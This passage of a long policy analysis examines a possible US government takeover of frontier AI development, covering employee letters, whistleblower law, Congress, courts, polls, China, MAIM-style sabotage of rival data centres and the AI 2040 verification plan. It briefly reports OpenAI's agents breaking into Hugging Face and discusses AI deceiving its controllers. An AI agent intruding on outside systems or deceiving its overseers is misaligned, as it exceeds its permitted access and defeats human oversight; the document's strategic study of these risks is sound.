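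thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives an early breakdown by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate the support among the people a project would most need. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement, but xAI's staff did not sign it.

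Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signers had played down the danger, and that "security measures" would be useless against self-improving AI. thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately vague but thinks this is why so many people signed. The letter gained that broad support by asking for little, and none of the signers promised to stop work if the government ignored it. It therefore put less pressure on anyone than the Maven protest had.

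It is hard to say what the letter achieved. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute writes in Townhall that the letter led to Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and that the essay led to the White House Accord. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about two weeks before the letter, which could explain much of what followed. Amodei also signed the letter, so it may have reflected his views more than it changed them. Trump continued to reject a slowdown.

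Companies cannot easily coordinate a slowdown by themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signers, mentioned that it would raise antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Staff can press their employers to ask for an exemption, but only the government can grant it.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees who cannot change a project from within may want to warn somebody outside it. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. They wanted protection from retaliation and asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

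California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of them legal protection. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality, and a company can be reckless without breaking the law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect a wider group of employees and contractors.

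Classifying the project would greatly reduce these options. Intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. If they tell a newspaper instead, they may go to prison, whatever their motives. The government can also withdraw their security clearances, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the board which hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in 2020 with Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress of a whistleblower's complaint about Ukraine.

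### Would automated research end their leverage?

If AI did all the research, the project would lose nothing when its researchers walked out. Tomasik makes this argument more generally. Human rulers have always had to worry about rebellion, he writes, but a computer can reprogram its servants "to want to obey", so whoever gains central authority over them is unlikely to lose it from within.

How much a walkout would hurt the project depends on its rivals as well as on automation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research runs at ten times the normal speed, and would still run at five times without people. If OpenBrain were five years of normal progress ahead of a rival that also worked at ten times the normal speed, a walkout would let the rival catch up in a year, so the staff would still have considerable power. If the rival worked at only twice the normal speed, OpenBrain would keep pulling ahead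 even without its staff. A local takeoff therefore weakens researchers both by automating their jobs and by leaving no rival that could catch up if they quit.

Tomasik's argument assumes that the people in charge can reliably make AI pursue their goals. If they can't, they will need someone to check whether the AI is deceiving them, and researchers could refuse to certify a model they don't trust. This would give researchers influence only over leaders who care whether the AI is deceptive. That influence would also depend on a small group, perhaps a few dozen people, so security staff could quickly trace any leak.

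In 2026 researchers still had most of their old leverage, because even at Anthropic AI led only about a quarter of the research, by the company's own estimate. Researchers who want to bargain over safety rules would have more leverage if they started while that share is low.

### Evaluators and the president's advisers

Outside evaluators could notice a local takeoff early if they could see how a company used its chips. Thayer says the White House Accord commits each developer to embed such evaluators, though press reports in September described an outside auditor instead. He wants a second accord under which companies would use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve the public and businesses rather than to improve their own AI. He cites an estimate that they devote less than 40 per cent to using their systems.

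An evaluator who checked such a rule every week would notice if a company shifted chips from its customers to its own research, which might be one of the first signs of a takeoff. The rule would have to classify computing power by purpose, because running a thousand AI researchers counts as using the system, just as serving customers does. But evaluators have access only as long as the company or the government allows it. In a classified project, they would need security clearances from the government they were supposed to check.

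Advisers don't have that problem if the president trusts them. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, his adviser David Sacks talked him out of it in a last-minute call. White House staff had spent months negotiating over more oversight. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were surprised and unhappy. Bessent worried about AI-led attacks on banks. The order that Trump signed in June made early access to new models voluntary.

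The call probably changed that order a great deal, but it did not settle the policy. Within weeks the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, a much harsher measure than a review. An adviser has to win the same argument again whenever somebody else gets the president's attention. Stimson's influence over Kyoto's fate was more secure because he had the authority to take the city off the target list.

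### Congress

Only seven members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for. The law now requires the Defense Department to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, a classified programme with tighter limits on access than usual. The secretary of defense can still restrict some details to the senior Republican and Democrat on each committee. For covert operations, the president can notify only eight congressional leaders.

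Legislators who are told about a secret programme may still be unable to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance programme and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. A legislator briefed in a similar way on an AI project would need technical help even more than Rockefeller did.

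Congress also controls public money, and it can attach conditions to spending bills that the president needs. Officials sometimes evade these conditions. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, members of Ronald Reagan's staff sent them money from secret arms sales to Iran. An AI project might not need to break the law to get around Congress, because the companies already have enormous sums. A government that used security rules and contracts to direct the companies' spending would need very little money from Congress. Full nationalisation would give Congress much more influence, since it would have to approve the money to pay the owners.

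The elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). From January they can schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and block Trump's nominees. They will also help write the 12 annual bills that fund the government. Party leaders have promised many investigations, and the possible targets include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Elon Musk.

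New laws will be much harder to pass, because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Novak's count, a few days after the election, the Democrats had at least 54 and 252, with two Senate races and 25 House races undecided. Even if they won all of those, they would need 11 Republican senators and 13 Republican representatives. The veto threat is a serious obstacle to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed and set up a new Cabinet-level agency.

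The elections therefore improved Congress's chances of finding out about a project more than its chances of stopping one. Congress's best tool is probably a condition in a spending bill, because Trump couldn't veto the condition without also blocking money he wants.

### Courts

A judge can rule on an AI project only if somebody sues, and few people can sue over a secret project. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. The government can also ask judges to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit, which sometimes ends the case.

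The most likely plaintiff is the company, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so there may be no case if the company cooperates. Rulings also take time. Anthropic waited 171 days from filing its lawsuits to its first final judgment. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.6-fold in 171 days.

The election will also affect the courts in the longer run. NPR expects the Democratic Senate to halt the steady confirmation of Trump's judges, but that will have little effect on a takeoff that lasts months.

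### What voters told the pollsters

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to be slower and safer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

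In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards.

The answers varied with the alternative pollsters offered. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

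In a Public First poll for Politico, 48 per cent of respondents chose to pause the development of more powerful models, while 31 per cent chose to continue it for the sake of the benefits (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)). Trump's voters were more evenly split, at 44 to 40. Nearly half of them also thought that the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax.

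CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Thayer cites another poll, without naming the pollster, in which a majority wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence. The two results are compatible, since someone can want better medical software but not superintelligence.

None of this shows whether voters would support a takeover. Someone who wants AI under human control might trust the army more than a company, or much less. The midterms did not settle the question either, because voters were mainly angry about prices and corruption. But about seven in ten said Congress was doing too little to check the president, according to the Associated Press's *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). This suggests that many would want limits on a project he controlled.

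Voters will next choose a president in November 2028. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, AI could by then handle tasks about 64 times as long as in November 2026. Trump cannot run again, so voters' disapproval matters to him mostly through members of Congress and candidates who need their votes. Voters would also have to know what was happening. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants companies to disclose more about the AI they use internally, because he thinks the public cannot make democratic decisions without this information.

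### Research institutes and their funders

Outside researchers would rarely learn of a secret project in time, but they can supply officials with ideas and staff beforehand. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) comes from a programme that receives gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, among others. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, which can be true even though donors influence which questions get funded. Some of these donors also support other AI safety groups, so agreement between institutes may be less independent than it looks.

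Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, argues in *On the referendum #31* that rich people overlook very cheap ways to influence politics. He thinks stock markets quickly eliminate easy profits, but nothing similar happens in government. Sacks's phone call fits this view. But Cummings is generalising from a campaign he won, and people rarely write about cheap attempts that changed nothing.

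### Preparing before a takeover

Most of these groups would have more influence before a takeover than after it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people could not leave all of them to future AI systems. Micah Carroll of OpenAI made a similar point when he signed the July letter, warning that governments might urgently need trust and infrastructure that they could not build quickly.

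People could prepare by placing technically trained staff in government, agreeing on safety standards and drafting rules for a possible project. Staffing takes longest. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and a local takeoff might be over in less time. A new project could adopt standards that companies already follow more easily than it could invent its own in a crisis. A draft law can also shape the debate. In 1945 the War Department had its atomic energy bill ready first, and the scientists spent months fighting it.

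The main objection is that preparation might bring the takeover closer. Tomasik took this worry seriously in 2013, after a friend suggested that talking about an AI arms race might make governments start one sooner. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They thought the United States would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Aschenbrenner's forecast in Situational Awareness strengthens the worry because he expects the project to start once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that superintelligence is near. Persuading officials to prepare for it helps create that agreement.

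Tomasik replied that nobody could keep such a well-known idea secret, and that governments with decades to think would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic. His point about secrecy is even stronger now that presidents and chief executives discuss superintelligence in public, but his point about cooperation is weaker because governments may no longer have decades.

Preparation is worth the risk only if it does enough good. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover and a 50 per cent chance that a takeover, if it happens, goes badly. The chance of a bad takeover is then 10 per cent. If preparation raises the chance of a takeover to 25 per cent, it has to bring the chance that a takeover goes badly below 40 per cent to be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the danger from a company that nobody takes over.

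Leaders could also use the preparations for other purposes, much as the Pentagon used laws about sabotage to exclude Anthropic. Rules for vetting staff could let a president remove critics, and tools for pausing AI development could let the leading project stop its rivals' work while continuing its own in secret.

This argument is stronger against some preparations than others. A reckless president would gain little from stronger whistleblower laws or from technical advisers who work for Congress. An emergency power to direct AI companies is much riskier, because a president could use it and ignore any safeguards that were only recommendations. If Congress wants to create such a power, it could put the safeguards in the same act and make the power expire after a few months unless both chambers vote to renew it.

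## What could other countries do about such a project?

A foreign government that feared an American AI project could build its own, sabotage the American one, withhold something the Americans needed, or bargain for limits on both sides. China might be able to do all of these. Most American allies could only withhold or bargain, and in a local takeoff they might have only months to do so.

### How China directs its AI companies

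China has gone further towards soft nationalisation than the United States. State funds pay for parts of the industry that private investors find too slow or risky. The third round of the national chip fund, from May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars), and a national AI fund set up in early 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (8 billion dollars).

The Chinese state also holds special shares, which are small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 state-backed investors bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and got one of its three board seats. The American government took a 10 per cent stake in Intel but did not get a board seat.

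Chinese officials restrict some AI staff directly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports said some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* said those forces want AI mainly to make decisions faster than an enemy can.

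A Chinese leader who wanted a company's model could therefore probably get it without a new law or a long court case. But using this power has drawbacks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after trying to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as officials had encouraged. Johansen and Kruck found the same trade-off between competence and control in American weapons policy.

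### "Two bombs, one satellite"

China has its own precedent for a Manhattan Project. Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. The Soviet Union promised a sample bomb in 1957, refused to deliver it in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year. The Chinese carried on alone through a famine, and from November 1962 a committee of 15 senior officials under Premier Zhou Enlai could order any ministry to help. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, then launched a satellite in 1970. The Chinese call the whole effort "two bombs, one satellite".

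The United States accidentally helped China's missile programme. In 1950, US officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, because they suspected he was a communist. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the programme.

China's atomic bomb project shows that the state can concentrate scarce experts on one goal for years, but not that it can get results quickly, since the first bomb took almost ten years from the decision to build one. China would start an AI project with far more expertise than it had in 1955, but it would be short of the best chips, and no committee could fix that by decree.

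Most of the evidence suggests that China has not started such a project. Several Chinese companies compete to build the best models and release the weights of many of them for anyone to download, which would make no sense for a secret weapons project. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. The government's main AI plan, from August 2025, aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use the technology. The national AI fund would cover about four days of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. On the other hand, Xi Jinping has called for a "new whole-nation system" for key technologies, a phrase that recalls the bomb programme, and the travel limits suggest that officials see AI researchers as a national asset.

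China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was "many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Ordering so few chips is evidence against an all-out race to superintelligence, but it could also fit a government preparing for a contest lasting decades.

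China probably had no centralised project in late 2026. But the state could create one quickly from companies it already influences, and a visible American project would be the most obvious reason to do it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would interfere with a national project. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer. An American project might leave China at the mercy of the United States if it succeeded, and could endanger China as well if the Americans lost control of their AI. China would therefore have reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

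Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin by spying. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling with malware, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building. If every government expects this, none should think the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that states spell out these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

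Sabotage would be unusually effective during a local takeoff. Gladstone AI estimated that a cheap attack could disable a large data centre for six months. If the project was advancing at ten times the normal pace, it would lose the equivalent of five years of normal progress. A project with several data centres would lose less.

The threat works only if the rival can see the project and attack it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let other states in. Security may have been at roughly that level in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not a capable state. A government project would aim for much stronger security. *Against racing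 to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Other countries could find it hard to detect such a project even if its security were poor. Satellites can find a data centre, but in a local takeoff much of the progress might come from better algorithms running on existing chips. A sudden stop in publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. AI companies already publish so little that stopping would reveal less.

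Other governments would also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has begun a takeoff. Intelligence officers would notice 90 per cent of real takeoffs, but would also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. An alarm would then be right only about 27 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare event. A government might risk some quiet sabotage on such evidence, but launching a missile would be reckless.

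The threat of attack also needs a threshold. Research automation increases gradually, so the leading country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Governments could agree on a measurable marker, such as AI systems running a whole research programme without people, but they would have to check for it inside a rival's most secret laboratory.

The most serious objection to sabotage is the risk of escalation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm broke roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviets, but decided against it even though China had no nuclear weapons yet. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be far riskier because the US and China are both now nuclear powers.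 Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, the same rating they give to a US National Project. They think the risk of losing control of AI would be lower than with a National Project, though, because development would be slower.

According to the Longterm Wiki, the proposal's defenders reply that MAIM describes a situation that already exists and could help states move towards agreements and verification. They are right that governments can already sabotage one another's data centres, but the threat may not stop a national project. A president who doubted that China would dare to attack, or believed the project was nearly finished, might go ahead. The proposal seems most useful as a warning to officials planning a national project that they should expect attacks from rivals.

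### What allies could withhold

America's allies would be unlikely to attack an American project, but they make many of the things it would need. According to Belfield, each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

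Other countries' influence in a local takeoff would depend on timing. If Taiwan stopped selling new chips, the project's existing ones would keep working. If the project's stock of chips would normally double in a year, then six months into an embargo it would still have about 71 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had. Withholding new chipmaking machines would take even longer to matter, because a chip factory takes years to build and equip.

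| What the project would need | Main foreign suppliers | When the project would feel the loss | Why they might not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad | Host countries, such as the United Arab Emirates | Within hours | Loss of American chips and investment |
| Independent tests | UK AI Security Institute | Within weeks, if officials valued the results | Washington could end its access |
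| Researchers | Many, including Britain, Canada, India and China | Within months, until AI replaces them | Governments cannot easily order people home |
| New chips and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Within months | Both rely on American military protection |
| Servicing for chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan | Within months | The machines contain American parts |
| New chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan | After years | As above |

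Data centres abroad give other countries their quickest source of leverage, because the host government can cut the power or send in the police. The United States may soon remove that leverage. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, and announced penalties for those that try (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). A project that ran entirely at home would be much less exposed to foreign governments, although it would still need foreign chips.

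Britain's AI Security Institute tests American companies' models before release, by agreement with the companies, so British officials might notice a sudden improvement early. If Google DeepMind pulled ahead, Britain could also have legal authority over much of its staff, because the company has its headquarters in London. But if the leader was Anthropic or OpenAI, the institute would see only what the company chose to share. A classified American project could abruptly end the testing arrangement, as Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946.

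Allies would find most of these threats hard to carry out. Taiwan could hardly cut off chips to an American military project while relying on American forces to deter China. Churchill never bargained with his right to refuse the use of the bomb. Modern allies might do better if several acted together and asked for something modest, such as seats on a safety board, before the project had what it needed from them.

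### An American project with allies inside it

Belfield proposes giving allies such a place from the beginning. The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership to carry out the largest training runs together at well-guarded sites. They would agree on a pilot project, run it, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining national and private projects, and finally negotiate with adversaries. He thinks this would be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening than a project run by one country or a few technology companies.

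Two other institutions would support the partnership. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that each country regulated its AI companies properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country that failed the check could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would therefore give countries a reason to join all parts of the scheme.

Cost was one of Belfield's main arguments for a partnership. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, and that almost no company could pay the hundreds of billions of dollars this would take. The biggest American technology companies now invest on that scale, so they may not need governments' money. The case for a partnership therefore depends more on legitimacy and on what the allies supply.

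Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on huge numbers of chips, for instance through big algorithmic improvements. A local takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement might bring such improvements. He also says that building the institutions could take years or decades, so the partnership would need to start well before a takeoff. An American government whose own company was already far ahead would have little reason to share that lead. It might also worry about espionage, since Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as a member of an allied team.

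### When would rivals agree to slow down?

Carl Shulman argued in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) that rivals in AI might have more to gain from an agreement than rivals in an ordinary arms race. If AI could improve itself very quickly, the winner of a race might be able to disarm everyone else, which gives each state a powerful reason to hurry. But hurrying makes an accident more likely, and an accident with such an AI would hurt the winner as well as the losers. Ordinary arms races have less of this shared danger. Shulman also thought that advanced AI might help states verify and enforce a treaty.

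He later worked with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom on a mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI works safely if it finishes first. Going from full care to none gains a team one unit of speed. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams hate to lose. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

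Suppose there are two teams, and both know the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its care is more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's care is *s*, the follower could win with care just under *s* − Δ, and winning would be worth that same amount to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower therefore gambles if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader sets its care at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the follower won't gamble, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

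With a lead of a quarter of a unit and full enmity, the leader's care is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, care rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect. In this model, a large enough lead makes a local takeoff completely safe, because the leader can take all the care it wants.

The model assumes that taking more care makes AI safer, which leaves out Barnett and Scher's view that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed. It also gives the follower no way to attack the leader, although MAIM predicts that a follower would do so once it could no longer catch up. In the model, teams take more risks, on average, when they know more about one another's capabilities. Transparency between countries could therefore make a race worse unless it came with enforceable limits.

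### The bargain in *AI 2040*

The most detailed proposal for enforceable limits is "Plan A", in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a successor to *AI 2027*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas without the deal AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but says it is not its best guess about the future.

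hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events:

1. Each country publicly declares its AI computing power.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably by verifying that chips are only running existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". All frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.
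4. Governments make progress reversible, so that either side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses.

The deal would have no world regulator. Each country would control its own companies and the others would check that it did, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed a co-author of the plan. Dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders, so the deal would turn a possible local takeoff into a slow, diffuse one.

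*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains how, under a deal, the United States and China could each threaten to destroy some of the other's computing power. Each could hold kill switches for the other's chips. They could also put new data centres where the other country could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Only chips built after the deal would be at risk. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the new chips would make up half of it after one year and seven-eighths after three, so the threat would be weakest at the start, when trust was lowest.

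Verification means checking whether declared data centres are obeying the rules and whether anybody has hidden others. An inspector could check the declared ones by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a secret training run, though the inspector would not see the content of its work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for analysing sensitive data without revealing it. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost less than ten billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

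They also say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project with the remaining 1 per cent could not keep pace with the open ones, but it would still get steadily more dangerous in absolute terms because it could use the published algorithms too. If efficiency kept tripling every year, in a little over four years that 1 per cent could do as much as all of the computing power does today. The plan therefore works only if the open projects stay ahead, which makes a long pause risky.

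Critics doubt the plan's politics more than its engineering. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but objects that the plan details how to make chips visible and destructible, with almost nothing on how the governments would make decisions. The two sides would know what was being trained but would not have agreed who could veto it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. He adds that vulnerable data centres could encourage a country to strike first or react to a false alarm. Nuclear submarines make deterrence more stable because they can survive an attack, which these data centres could not.

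Friedman's comparison is strong, but losing a data centre in Mongolia would be much less frightening than losing a city, so leaders would have less reason to strike in a panic. The bigger difficulty is getting the leading country to sign. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and to lose control of its AI, in which case it would lose little by giving up its lead. A president who believed in a local takeoff might think the lead was large and the AI controllable. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on who should take the first risk under the Baruch Plan, and under Plan A the leading country would have to take most of that risk.

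### The American–Chinese talks after Shenzhen

Actual negotiations are still far from this. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September 2026 during trade talks, which Beijing called candid and constructive (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Roytburg's article calls this their first AI dialogue, but officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Days after the September talks, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

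Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, warn each other directly of serious incidents and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

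Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The account also mentions an action plan for the whole relationship, not for AI in particular. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or date. This was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

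Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons was narrower, but it is harder to deny because the White House published it.

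On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China threatened countermeasures, and its control over minerals such as gallium and germanium gives the threat some force (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

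None of these agreements limits what either country can train. The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and the victim had to decide whether it was an act of war. It would help less with a local takeoff, because a sudden gain in research speed is not an accident, and the government that made the gain would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The two governments would first have to agree to warn each other about rapid progress inside a laboratory.
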